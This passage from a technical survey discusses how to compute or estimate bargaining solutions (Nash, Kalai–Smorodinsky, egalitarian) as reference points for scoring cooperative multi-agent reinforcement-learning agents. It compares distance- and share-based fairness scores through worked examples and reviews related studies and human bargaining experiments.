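Their proof starts from a known APX-hard problem, dividing indivisible items among several users to maximise the geometric mean of the users' total values. They turn each item into one state of a decision process that visits the states in a fixed order. In each state, the controller gives the item to one user, who receives its value as a reward. A complete episode is an allocation of the items, and its welfare is the welfare of that allocation. An efficient method for finding near-optimal policies would therefore also find near-optimal allocations. Randomising doesn't help, because a random policy is a lottery over allocations and its average welfare can't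 exceed that of the best allocation.

The difficulty in the proof comes from the items being indivisible, not from uncertainty or size, since the process has no chance events and only as many states as items. Under expected returns, giving a user an item with probability one half counts the same as giving that user half the item. The items become divisible, so the concave program for the Nash solution applies. Fan and colleagues likewise note that the optimal policy for expected returns can be computed efficiently.

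An evaluator can easily compute the geometric mean of the gains in each logged episode, provided that no agent ended an episode below its disagreement payoff, and then average the results. The hardness affects only the reference point, the best average that any policy could have achieved, which may be infeasible to compute. The program for expected returns gives an upper limit on this average, because the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average. The limit can be far too high. When two users compete for a single item worth 1 to each, the limit is 0.5, but the geometric mean is zero whoever gets the item.

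## Estimating the solutions in environments that can only be simulated

The exact programs for the three solutions need a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A simulator returns only the next observations and rewards for the actions the agents take, so the evaluator has to estimate from these samples what the agents could have achieved together.

### Why exact computation fails

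An exact program needs separate variables for every state. An image of eight by eight black-or-white pixels can take 2⁶⁴ values, about 18 quintillion, and agents usually see far larger images. Longer horizons and more agents multiply the number of variables.

Hidden information makes the problem harder because an agent that sees only part of the state has to act on its whole history of observations. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, choosing between two actions each time, and receives one of two possible observations between decisions. It can face 1,023 different observation histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits.

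Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method avoids this growth in general. In their model, several agents share one reward, each agent sees only its own observations, and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward. With two or more agents, this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, a class that provably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Known methods would most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If a single controller sees the full state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even when their combined observations reveal the state. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve the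 problem in every case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a grid of a given size can be filled with given types of square tile without breaking rules about which types may be neighbours. In the game, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the positions coincide and the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles are incompatible, or if the tile in the top left corner is wrong. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both have memorised the same valid tiling. For a grid about a million squares wide, 80 coin flips are enough to pick both positions, but each agent's policy has to name a tile for about a trillion squares.

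This result applies to the ideal payoff. If the other agents' disagreement payoffs are too low to rule out any joint policy, agent 1's ideal payoff is the highest return it could get if every agent worked only for agent 1. Computing it is the problem Bernstein and colleagues studied, with agent 1's reward as the shared reward, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires doing this once for each agent. The Nash and egalitarian solutions don't need ideal payoffs, but they are no easier to compute in the worst case, because all three solutions select the joint policy with the highest return when all agents have the same reward function and disagreement payoff. Garrido-Merchán notes that such a game is a decentralised control problem by definition.

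He also describes an exact way to rewrite the decentralised problem as a single-agent one. This requires knowing the probability of every transition and observation, so it helps with planning in a known model but not directly with learning from samples. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular environment may be much easier. But an evaluator who can only simulate usually has no proof that a search has found the best joint policy.

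An evaluator can estimate the payoff set by training teams and measuring their payoffs. Apart from sampling noise, the measured payoffs are all reachable, but training may miss better teams, so the estimate approaches the payoff set from the inside. The teams must also work under the same restrictions as the agents being scored. A central controller that sees the whole state gives only an upper bound on what agents with partial views can achieve, and it may not give even that if its training is imperfect.

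### Products and minimums do not add up over time

Standard reinforcement learning relies on returns being sums. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so the best way to continue doesn't depend on what the agents have already earned. It can depend on past earnings when the objective is a product or minimum of the agents' returns.

Suppose the last decision of an episode gives either a payoff of 3 to agent 1 or a payoff of 2 to agent 2, and both disagreement payoffs are zero.

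| Earned so far | After 3 to agent 1 | After 2 to agent 2 | Larger product | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (4, 4) | (1, 6) | 3 to agent 1 | 3 to agent 1 |
| (4, 1) | (7, 1) | (4, 3) | 2 to agent 2 | 2 to agent 2 |

A team that maximises the sum should always give 3 to agent 1. A team that maximises the product or the minimum has to know the running totals, even though the environment's state is the same in both rows. Fan and colleagues therefore changed Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their version stores a separate estimate for each user and adds what that user has already received when choosing actions. In two simulated environments, it reached a substantially higher Nash welfare than three alternatives: the best fixed weighting of the users' rewards, the best mixture of policies that each served one user, and the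 same learned estimates without the running totals. They also proved that its estimates converge, which is weaker than proving that it finds the best policy. The method trains one controller that serves several users, so these tests don't show how well it would work for agents with separate observations.

Running totals matter when the evaluator scores each episode. If the evaluator scores expected returns instead, the value of one more unit for agent 1 depends on the policy's average return for agent 1, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

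### Training reference teams

The most direct route is to train a team on a welfare function and use its payoffs as the reference point. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained to maximise a chosen welfare function could serve as such a team. For the Nash solution on expected returns, the evaluator can use ordinary learning algorithms by repeating four steps:

1. Measure the current team's expected gains over many episodes.
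2. Multiply each agent's reward by one over its measured gain, and add the results to form a single shared reward.
3. Train a new team on this reward.
4. Find the lottery between the current and new teams that gives the largest product, and make it the current team.

These weights come from the slope of the logarithm of the product, as in projected gradient ascent. In the payoff set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), suppose the first team reaches (4, 4). Both weights are then 1/4. The shared reward is 2 at (4, 4) and 2.5 at (10, 0), so training produces a new team that reaches (10, 0). The best lottery plays the new team one time in six and the first team otherwise, which gives (5, 3.33), the Nash solution. The next weights are 0.2 and 0.3. The lottery scores 2 under these weights and no outcome scores more, so the search ends.

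The lottery in step 4 is essential because (4, 4), (10, 0) and every mixture of them score the same under the final weights. A team trained on those weights alone could therefore end up at (10, 0), where the product is zero. If the agents have no shared signal, a lottery between teams is not allowed, and the evaluator has to train single teams on the product itself, perhaps from many starting points.

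For the egalitarian solution, the evaluator can instead shift weight towards whichever agent has the smaller gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution first requires one training run per agent to estimate that agent's ideal payoff. The evaluator can then use the same method, but with each agent's gain measured as a fraction of its greatest possible gain. An error in an estimated ideal payoff carries over into these fractions and the estimated solution.

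### Tracing the frontier

A reference team for one welfare function provides little information about the other solutions. To estimate all three from the same data, the evaluator can treat the agents' returns as separate objectives and trace the Pareto frontier, as researchers do in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The simplest method is to train teams on many weighted sums of the returns. Each successful run finds a corner of the frontier, and a shared lottery over the corners can reach the points between them. Without a lottery, this method misses any outcome where the frontier curves inward between corners, however fair that outcome is.

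If agent 1's return has weight w and agent 2's has weight 1 − w, the best outcome in the example is (0, 5) for w below 0.2, (4, 4) for w between 0.2 and 0.4, and (10, 0) for w above 0.4. An evaluator who tries only w = 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss (4, 4). Dividing each return by its estimated ideal payoff before weighting makes (4, 4) the best outcome at equal weights.

A better procedure chooses each weight from the results so far. After finding (0, 5) and (10, 0), the evaluator picks w = 1/3, the weight at which both score the same, 3.33. The next run finds (4, 4), which scores 4 at that weight. Repeating this step for (4, 4) and each of the first two outcomes gives weights of 0.2 and 0.4, where no outcome scores more than those already found. Five perfect training runs therefore recover the whole frontier. With imperfect runs, finding no better outcome may just mean that training failed.

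The frontier is much harder to cover with more agents. Fan and colleagues train single policies because the frontier's size can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. The averages that Zhao and colleagues criticise include the usual measures of how well solutions cover a frontier, so a good average is not enough to show that a search has succeeded. Researchers can test frontier methods on learned agents with *MOMAland* (2024), a public collection of more than ten environments for several agents with several objectives, with baseline algorithms. *MOMAland* reports that some of its challenges have no known solution concept, so an evaluator can't look up a correct reference point for all of them.

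### Solving a game built from trained policies

An evaluator can collect policies for each agent and test them in combination instead of training whole teams. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues use Policy-Space Response Oracles, which starts with one policy per agent, such as random play. Each round, the method simulates every combination of policies to fill a table of average payoffs, called an empirical game. It then selects a mixture of the policies in the table and trains a new policy for each agent to do as well as possible against the other agents when they play that mixture. The new policies join the pool for the next round.

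The table is an ordinary game with known payoffs, so projected gradient ascent can find its Nash solution, and linear programs can find its Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. However, its entries are estimates, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of agents and policies. Five agents with twenty policies each give 3.2 million combinations.

Li and colleagues tested different ways of choosing the mixture on Colored Trails, a negotiation game for three players. Two players each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, who accepts one offer or neither. Players then spend chips to move towards a flag. They gain 10 points for each chip they have left and lose 25 for each tile between them and the flag. The researchers measured how far the average outcome lay from the Pareto frontier. A method that maximised the Nash product over joint choices came closest, 3 points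 closer than the next best, and five of the six best methods used the Nash solution in some form. This shows that the method finds nearly efficient outcomes, but not that those outcomes are near the Nash solution.

The pool can also lack cooperative policies because each new policy is a selfish best response. In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3) and mutual defection gives (1, 1). If the pool starts with random play, every best response is to defect, so the pool never gains a policy that always cooperates. With (1, 1) as the disagreement point, the highest product of gains in the table is 1.56, from two random players who get 2.25 each. Two cooperators would have a product of 4, which is 2.56 times the maximum estimated from the table.

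The evaluator can reduce this risk by adding members of teams trained on weighted sums or welfare functions. Li and colleagues also trained some policies using a look-ahead search for outcomes with a high product of payoffs, not just a high payoff for the agent.

### Searching with few expensive simulations

When each evaluation takes hours, tracing a frontier may cost too much. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, search for one point on it directly. Their method chooses a small number of settings, which for trained agents could be the weights on each agent's reward. One evaluation would then consist of training a team with those weights and measuring its payoffs. The search has five steps:

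1. Evaluate a small number of settings spread over the whole range.
2. Fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each objective. It predicts the result of any setting and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Draw many complete sets of results that are consistent with the data, and compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of each.
4. Evaluate the setting that should most reduce the spread of these solutions.
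5. Update the models and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

The method divides its effort between the region around the likely solution and the extreme outcomes that determine the ideal payoffs. Binois and colleagues tested it on two artificial problems with known solutions, one with four objectives and a limit of 70 evaluations, the other with six and a limit of 90. For each outcome, they calculated the fraction of its greatest possible gain that each objective achieved, and took the smallest. They then measured the gap between this value at the outcome found and at the true solution. When the search could consider every candidate setting, the average gap shrank roughly exponentially with more evaluations, and a couple of runs found the exact solution. The method clearly outperformed a simpler one that alternated between searching for the ideal payoffs, the disagreement point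 and the solution.

On the four-objective problem, an algorithm designed to cover the frontier did worse than random search at finding the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although it performs very well by the usual measure of coverage. A well-covered frontier can still have a gap where a reference point lies. The researchers also could not simplify the six-objective problem by ignoring some objectives, because keeping only two greatly reduced the smallest fraction, on average.

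Two further tests had no known answer. One tuned a neural network for eight objectives, including accuracy and training time, and the other fitted a simulation of a building's occupants to nine target values. In the second, only 55 of the 400 evaluated settings were worse than some other setting on every objective, so the Pareto frontier excluded few of them. The researchers used the worst value of each objective on the frontier as its disagreement payoff, which seemed to be the hardest part to learn. The uncertainty was smallest when they fixed some disagreement payoffs in advance. An evaluator of learned agents who has already measured the disagreement point avoids much of this difficulty but still has to estimate the ideal payoffs.

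None of these problems involved several learning agents, and the largest had 13 adjustable settings. A neural-network policy can have millions of parameters, so researchers can use the method to choose how to train a team but not to replace the training.

### Predicting the Nash solution

A trained model could avoid the search by predicting the solution from a description of the agents. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents such a model for negotiations between two agents. It takes each agent's disagreement payoff, budget and priority weight as input. The model is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in steps until they form a plausible pair of payoffs. During the last steps, a correction pushes the payoffs towards a larger Nash product and penalises any payoff below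 the agent's disagreement payoff.

The researchers tested the model on artificial negotiations and on two collections of human ones: CaSiNo, in which people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and one from Deal or No Deal. The table shows what share of the best Nash product the predicted payoffs reached.

| Test | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial negotiations | 24.3% | 99.5% |
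| CaSiNo | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

The correction helps because human negotiators often accept inefficient deals, and a model that only imitates them does the same. The near-perfect result on artificial data is less impressive because Singh and colleagues assume that the frontier is a circular arc of radius 1. With the frontier and the disagreement point known, a simple search along the arc finds the Nash solution without any learned model. They also chose the strength and timing of the correction by its results on the test data, so all three results in the right-hand column are optimistic.

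The same assumption casts doubt on the results for human negotiations. For Deal or No Deal, the reported products and percentages imply an average best product of 0.50. This is the best product on the arc when both disagreement payoffs are zero, which suggests that the benchmark was calculated from the arc rather than from the possible divisions of the items. If two people value every item identically, their payoffs sum to 1 and their product cannot exceed 0.25, but the best point on the arc has a payoff of 0.71 for each of them.

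A trained team's payoffs are known to be reachable, but a predicted pair of payoffs may be unreachable or far below the best. If a predicted pair really had only 54 per cent of the best Nash product, agents at the true Nash solution would score 184 per cent against it. Until someone tests these models on frontiers of unknown shape, an evaluator can use a prediction to decide where to search but should not use it as the reference point.

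### How estimation errors distort the scores

The effect of an incomplete search depends on which outcomes it misses. The table shows the estimated solutions for the set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), assuming the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agents can always waste payoff.

| Result of the search | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every corner | (4, 4) | (5, 3.33) | (5.71, 2.86) |
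| Finds (8, 1.33) but misses (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, 3.33) | (5.16, 3.23) |
| Misses (0, 5) | (4, 4) | (5, 3.33) | (6.25, 2.50) |
| Misses (4, 4) | (3.33, 3.33) | (5, 2.50) | (5, 2.50) |

The errors in the second and third rows have the same kind of effect as the earlier cap on agent 1's payoff. They leave the Nash and egalitarian solutions unchanged but move the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution against the agent whose ideal payoff the search underestimates. When the search misses (10, 0), agent 1's ideal payoff appears to be 8, and its payoff at the reference point falls from 5.71 to 5.16. The estimated set in that row still has 96 per cent of the true area, so a measure of overall coverage would barely reflect the error.

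Missing (4, 4) moves all three solutions because the estimated frontier becomes a straight line from (0, 5) to (10, 0). The largest product on that line is 12.5, compared with a true maximum of 16.67. Agents that reach (4, 3.5), which has a product of 14, would score 112 per cent of the estimated maximum but 84 per cent of the true one.

A score above 100 per cent shows that the reference point is wrong, because no reachable outcome can exceed the true maximum. Either the search missed a better outcome, sampling noise inflated the agents' payoffs, or the agents used a signal or information that the reference teams did not have. Adding the new outcome to the estimated set and recomputing removes this warning sign, but the score can still be too high. In the example, this raises the best product to 14.58 and lowers the agents' score to 96 per cent, which is still 12 percentage points too high.

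A score below 100 per cent does not show that the reference point is correct. With (4, 4) missing from the estimate, agents at (8, 1.33) score 85 per cent on the product, but their true score is 64 per cent. The evaluator could have detected this error by comparing the outcome with the estimated frontier, where agent 2 gets only 1 when agent 1 gets 8. The same comparison reveals the error at (4, 3.5) under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, where the score of 80 per cent gives no sign of it. Evaluators should check whether an observed outcome lies outside the estimated payoff set, whatever its score.

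If the disagreement point is correct and sampling noise is negligible, an incomplete search can only raise Nash and egalitarian scores, and it raises every agent team's score by the same factor, so the teams' ranking doesn't change. Kalai–Smorodinsky scores can rise or fall, and the ranking can change. For example, suppose (4, 3.5) and (7, 2) tie in the true set because each outcome gives the worse-off agent, measured by the fraction of its ideal payoff it receives, 40 per cent. If the search puts agent 1's ideal payoff at 8 instead of 10, the smaller fraction rises to 50 per cent for the first outcome but stays at 40 per cent for the second.

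Sampling noise pushes the reference point the other way. Suppose an evaluator measures the welfare of 100 equally good teams, each with a standard error of 0.2. The team with the highest measured welfare will appear about 0.5 better than it is, because the evaluator selected it partly for its luck. Measuring that team again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

### Checking a reference point

Several training runs with different random seeds give a first indication of whether the search is reliable. If one run has a 30 per cent chance of finding (4, 4), five independent runs will all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and ten will miss it 3 per cent of the time. The evaluator should measure the best result again and use that as the reference, rather than the average, because a reference point is meant to be a maximum. If only one run in ten finds the best result, that is a reason to keep searching.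 More seeds won't help if an algorithm cannot find some kind of cooperation, so the evaluator also needs different algorithms, preferably some that train on a shared reward and some that train selfish agents.

The estimated frontier should include every joint policy anyone has trained in the environment, including early checkpoints, failed experiments and the agents being scored. A team that performed badly on its own objective may still have found an extreme outcome that determines another agent's ideal payoff. Binois and colleagues similarly combined 150 observations from three optimisation runs to estimate the ideal and disagreement points for the neural network. Whenever new policies are added, the evaluator has to recompute all earlier scores, or new agents will face a stricter standard than old ones.

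The reference point also needs an interval. One way to estimate it is to resample the training runs and episodes many times, recompute the three solutions from each sample, and report how much they vary. Binois and colleagues computed error bars for their fractions from many plausible pairs of ideal and disagreement points. These intervals reflect only uncertainty about the outcomes the search found. If no run finds (4, 4), the interval for the best product may be narrow and centred on 12.5, far from the true 16.67.

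The rules of the environment sometimes set an upper limit on the product of the payoffs. If they imply that the two payoffs can never total more than 10, the product cannot exceed 25, so agents at (4, 3.5), whose product is 14, score at least 56 per cent. The best product found after adding their own outcome to the pool was 14.58, so they score at most 96 per cent. The true score of 84 per cent lies in this range, which is wide because the search has established little.

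The strongest check is to run the same search on a version of the environment small enough to solve exactly, with fewer agents, a smaller map or a shorter horizon. The evaluator can then compare the estimated solutions with the true ones and see which outcomes the search tends to miss. The small version has to preserve the agents' conflict and limited information, because a search that works with full information may fail without it. Testing several sizes is better than testing one because it shows how the search's accuracy changes with size. If the search recovers 98 per cent of the best Nash product on a five-by-five map but only 85 per cent on an eight-by-eight map, it will probably recover less on the full map, and the evaluator should report Nash scores there as upper limits.

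## Scoring an outcome when the solutions disagree

Once the reference points are known, an evaluator still has to quantify how far an observed outcome falls short of them. In the earlier payoff set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0), and with a disagreement point of (0, 0), suppose one pair of trained agents reaches X = (6, 2.4) and another reaches Y = (4, 3.5). Both outcomes lie slightly below the frontier. Agent 1 does better at X and agent 2 does better at Y, so ranking the outcomes requires a standard of fairness.

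### Distances and shares

Most scores are either distances or shares. A distance is measured in a straight line from the observed outcome to a reference point. A share is the outcome's welfare value divided by the highest value any admissible joint policy attains. In the formulas below, gᵢ is agent i's gain, gᵢ* is its gain at the reference point, and hᵢ is its greatest possible gain.

| Score | Formula | Survives a change in one agent's reward unit? |
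|---|---|---|
| Distance to a solution | √Σ(gᵢ − gᵢ*)² | no |
| Nash share | product of the gᵢ, divided by its maximum | yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky share | smallest gᵢ/hᵢ, divided by its maximum | yes |
| Egalitarian share | smallest gᵢ, divided by its maximum | no |

For the two outcomes, these formulas give:

| Score | X = (6, 2.4) | Y = (4, 3.5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash share | 86% | 84% | X |
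| Kalai–Smorodinsky share | 84% | 70% | X |
| Egalitarian share | 60% | 88% | Y |
| Distance to the Nash solution | 1.37 | 1.01 | Y |
| Distance to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.54 | 1.83 | X |
| Distance to the egalitarian solution | 2.56 | 0.50 | Y |

The ranking depends on which solution is used. For the Nash solution, it also depends on the metric, because Y is closer to the solution but X has the larger Nash product.

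The two metrics can disagree because a distance does not distinguish a loss to everyone from a transfer between agents. The outcomes (4.5, 3) and (5.5, 3) are both 0.60 from the Nash solution, (5, 3.33). At the first, both agents get 10 per cent less than at the Nash solution, and the product is 81 per cent of the maximum. The second is on the frontier, and its product is 99 per cent of the maximum. A distance can also get worse when nobody loses. Moving from (5, 3) to (5.5, 3) helps agent 1 and does not hurt agent 2, but it increases the distance to the Nash solution from 0.33 to 0.60. A distance therefore violates Pareto monotonicity, the first of four axioms that Zhao and colleagues list for a fairness-aware score, which requires, roughly, that a score not get worse when some party gains and no party loses.

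Distances are nevertheless the usual measure of fairness in automated negotiation, according to the survey *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020). The survey lists the average distance to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the average distance to the frontier, and joint utility, computed as either a sum or a geometric mean. The most common measure of all is an agent's own average payoff. The survey notes that an agent whose payoff function is ten times another's will appear to perform much better even if both make identical decisions.

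Distances also depend on the units of reward. X is 1.37 from the Nash solution and (3.5, 3.5) is 1.51 from it. If the developer doubles agent 2's rewards, the distances become 2.12 and 1.54, so the order reverses although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Dividing each agent's gain by its greatest possible gain prevents this, but the score then depends on estimates of the ideal payoffs. The egalitarian share also depends on the units. With agent 2's rewards doubled, it is 84 per cent for X and 70 per cent for Y, the same as their Kalai–Smorodinsky shares.

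Percentages from different shares are not comparable either. If every agent's gain falls by 10 per cent, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian shares also fall by 10 per cent, but the Nash share falls by 19 per cent with two agents and by 65 per cent with ten. The nth root of the Nash share, where n is the number of agents, falls by 10 per cent in both cases. This root is 93 per cent for X and 92 per cent for Y.

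A high percentage can also mean little, because a random choice can score high too. A lottery that picks one of the three corners at random gives expected payoffs of (4.67, 3), with a Nash share of 84 per cent, a Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 82 per cent and an egalitarian share of 75 per cent. Its Nash product is 14, the same as Y's. X closes 15 per cent of the gap between this baseline and the best product, and Y closes none. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines a related quantity, the mean distance to the frontier over all possible outcomes. It describes the negotiation problem rather than the agents and, like the lottery, indicates how well agents could do by accident.

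### Kalai–Smorodinsky as a difference of ratios

The Kalai–Smorodinsky share above uses the smaller of the two fractions. Stastny and colleagues write the welfare function differently, as the absolute difference between two ratios:

| g₁/g₂ − h₁/h₂ |, restricted to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

The difference is zero at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so lower values are better. In the running example h₁/h₂ is 2, and the outcome (5.71, 2.86) gives 2 − 2 = 0. The outcome (0.02, 0.01) also gives 0, although the agents get almost nothing. The formula needs the restriction to the frontier because it doesn't measure efficiency. That restriction works for finding the solution but not for scoring, because learned agents usually end up below the frontier, as at X and Y, where the restricted formula is undefined.

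The formula also has a defect on the frontier. The outcomes (4, 4) and (7, 2) both give the worse-off agent 40 per cent of its ideal payoff, so they tie on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. The difference of ratios is 1 for (4, 4) and 1.5 for (7, 2), which favours the first. Numbering the agents the other way round changes the differences to 0.5 and 0.21, which favours the second, so the score isn't impartial. The score is also undefined when the agent in the denominator gains nothing, and multiplying one agent's rewards by a constant changes it. The smaller of the two agents' fractions of their ideal payoffs has none of these problems.

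### Separating waste from division

X and Y differ in how much payoff they waste and in how they divide the rest. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) measures how far each agreement between language-model agents is from the Nash solution and from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract. It scales each agent's payoff from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 at the agent's ideal outcome, so reward units do not affect either distance. On this scale, Y is closer to the Nash solution than X (0.11 versus 0.21) but wastes more payoff, because it is farther from the Pareto frontier (0.06 versus 0.03).

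The two distances overlap, because an outcome below the frontier is some distance from the Nash solution even if it divides the gains in the same proportion. Scaling up both agents' gains in proportion until the outcome reaches the frontier separates efficiency from division more cleanly. Efficiency is the observed gain as a fraction of the scaled-up gain, and the frontier point shows the same division without the inefficiency.

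X reaches the frontier at (6.25, 2.50), so its efficiency is 6/6.25, or 96 per cent. Y reaches it at (4.32, 3.78), so its efficiency is 92.5 per cent. The evaluator then computes the three shares at these frontier points, using the root for Nash.

| | Efficiency | Division, Nash | Division, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Division, egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 96% | 97% | 88% | 63% |
| Y | 92.5% | 99% | 76% | 95% |

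Multiplying efficiency by a division score gives the full share. For X under the egalitarian standard, 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.60. This works for all three solutions because scaling every gain by some number scales the smallest gain, the smallest fraction and the root of the product by the same number. Efficiency does not depend on reward units or on which solution the evaluator prefers, so the solutions disagree only in the division scores.

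The table also shows that X has the larger Nash product only because it wastes less. Y has the better division by the Nash standard, 99 per cent against 97. An evaluator who reported that X was "fairer by the Nash standard" would misstate the reason for its score.

A division score only shows how far an outcome is from a solution, so the evaluator should also report which agent benefits from the difference. At (6.25, 2.50), agent 1 gets more than any of the three solutions would give it. At (4.32, 3.78), it gets more than the egalitarian solution would give it but less than the other two would.

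Proportional scaling can fail when one or both agents gain nothing. If both gains are zero, there is no direction in which to scale, and the evaluator should record an efficiency of zero and leave the division blank. If only one agent gains nothing, scaling leads to an end of the frontier, where the division scores are normally zero. Zero is the right score for that division, but a small change in the outcome can then change the score a lot, especially under Nash. With three or more agents, the scaled-up outcome may also be only weakly Pareto optimal, so an outcome can score 100 per cent for efficiency even though one agent could gain more without the others losing anything.

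### Choosing a standard, or not choosing

An evaluator can deal with the remaining disagreement by choosing one solution before seeing the results and defending its axioms. If the rewards have no common unit, the choice is between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, and poor estimates of the ideal payoffs are a reason to avoid Kalai–Smorodinsky. Without this advance commitment, the developers of X could pick the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, those of Y could pick the egalitarian one, and each could publish a win. However, the result may depend entirely on an axiom that many readers reject. Someone who sees only "X 84 per cent, Y 70 per cent" would not know that another respectable standard puts Y ahead by 28 points.

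Reporting all three shares avoids that problem and takes almost no extra work, since the evaluator has usually computed the payoff set already. It also shows which comparisons don't depend on the choice of solution. For example, X beats (8, 1) on every share, by 86 to 48, 84 to 35 and 60 to 25 per cent. But the three shares don't settle whether X or Y is better. Counting how many favour each outcome would be a mistake, because the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the same after normalisation and the count would include one standard twice.

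Another method accepts any point on the frontier between the solutions. In the example, this stretch runs from (4, 4) to (5.71, 2.86). When the outcomes are scaled up to the frontier, Y falls inside the stretch and X falls outside it, because X favours agent 1 more than any of the three solutions does. With more than two agents, "between" has no obvious meaning, so the evaluator can check whether each agent gets at least its lowest payoff across the three solutions. In the example, these floors are 4 for agent 1 and 2.86 for agent 2. Y meets both, but X gives agent 2 only 84 per cent of its floor. Zhao and colleagues similarly fix in advance how much each party may have to concede, and penalise solutions outside the region that all parties accept.

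The advantage of a range is that an outcome fails only if it departs from every solution in the same direction. But the width of the range depends on the game. In a symmetric game the range is a single point, so agents fail if they depart even trivially from equality. On the straight frontier from (100, 0) to (0, 1), the range runs from (0.99, 0.99) to (50, 0.5) and covers almost half of the possible divisions. An evaluator without a common reward unit should leave out the egalitarian end. In the game containing Y, this raises agent 1's floor to 5, so Y fails as well.

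### The best score over a set of standards

Stastny and colleagues use a more generous method. They score a joint policy π by

NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π_d)].

Here W is a set of welfare functions and π_d is a joint policy that represents the failure to cooperate. For each function in W, the fraction is 0 at π_d and 1 at the best attainable value. The score is the highest of these fractions. In the experiments with agents trained on explicit welfare functions, W contained total payoff and a function that penalises inequality.

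They designed the score this way to measure whether agents cooperate at all. They argue that no single welfare function should decide this when the concern is that reasonable people disagree about which one to use. The score also makes environments with different payoffs comparable. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, if W contains the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, both conventions score 100 per cent, so the score favours neither B nor S. A mismatch scores 0, and two agents that each flip a private coin score 45 per cent.

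The score is too lenient as a measure of fairness. If W includes the sum, the outcome (10, 0) in the running example scores 100 per cent although agent 2 gets nothing. Adding a function to W never lowers an outcome's score, so including more functions can only make the test easier. The choice of functions can also change the ranking. With the sum and all three bargaining standards in W, Y scores 88 per cent and X 86. Without the egalitarian standard, Y drops to 84 and falls behind X. A compromise can also score lower than either extreme. In Bach or Stravinsky, the shared fair coin is the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it scores 90 per cent when W contains only the sum and the smaller payoff, less than either convention.

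Taking the maximum also allows each outcome to be scored by a different standard. Suppose one agent plays the running example in both seats. In the first seat it gets 5.71 and its partner gets 2.86, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the second seat both agents get 4, which is the egalitarian solution. The agent has received the most that any of the three solutions would give it in each seat, and each outcome scores 100 per cent. An evaluator can limit this by averaging each welfare function's scores over the games before taking the maximum. The average is then 85 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 86 per cent under the egalitarian standard, but still 97 per cent under Nash, because the product of the payoffs in both outcomes is close to that of the Nash solution.

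For a claim about fairness, it is best to name one solution in advance as the main standard and report the other two shares beside it. The best score over a set of solutions was designed to measure whether the agents cooperated on any reasonable terms, and it is better kept for that purpose.

### What people choose

Observing how people bargain might settle the choice of standard. *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) tested the axioms on thirty pairs of male undergraduates, with ten pairs assigned to each of three conditions. The members of each pair sat face to face and talked freely.

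| Condition | Nash prediction | Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction | What all ten pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one dollar | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| The same, but player 1 may get at most 60¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 37.5¢ and 62.5¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to player 1 and 1¢ to player 2 | 60¢ and 30¢ | 60¢ and 30¢ | 40¢ and 40¢ |

The second condition counts against Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the third counts against both scale-invariant rules. Only the egalitarian solution fits all three. The results are strikingly uniform, but the task was also very simple. Each player knew what the other's chips were worth, an equal split in cents was easy to find, and a pair that disagreed got nothing beyond the dollar each player had already received for taking part. Because the fallback was zero, equal gains and equal earnings were the same thing, so the experiment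 cannot show which the players wanted.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, separated the solutions' predictions in an experiment. They had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain in changing pairs over 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. Each pair had five minutes to chat and exchange proposals. Across twelve treatments, they varied the number of eggs per hen, the hens each person kept if talks failed, and a tax on high earnings. When both bargainers were in identical positions, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally.

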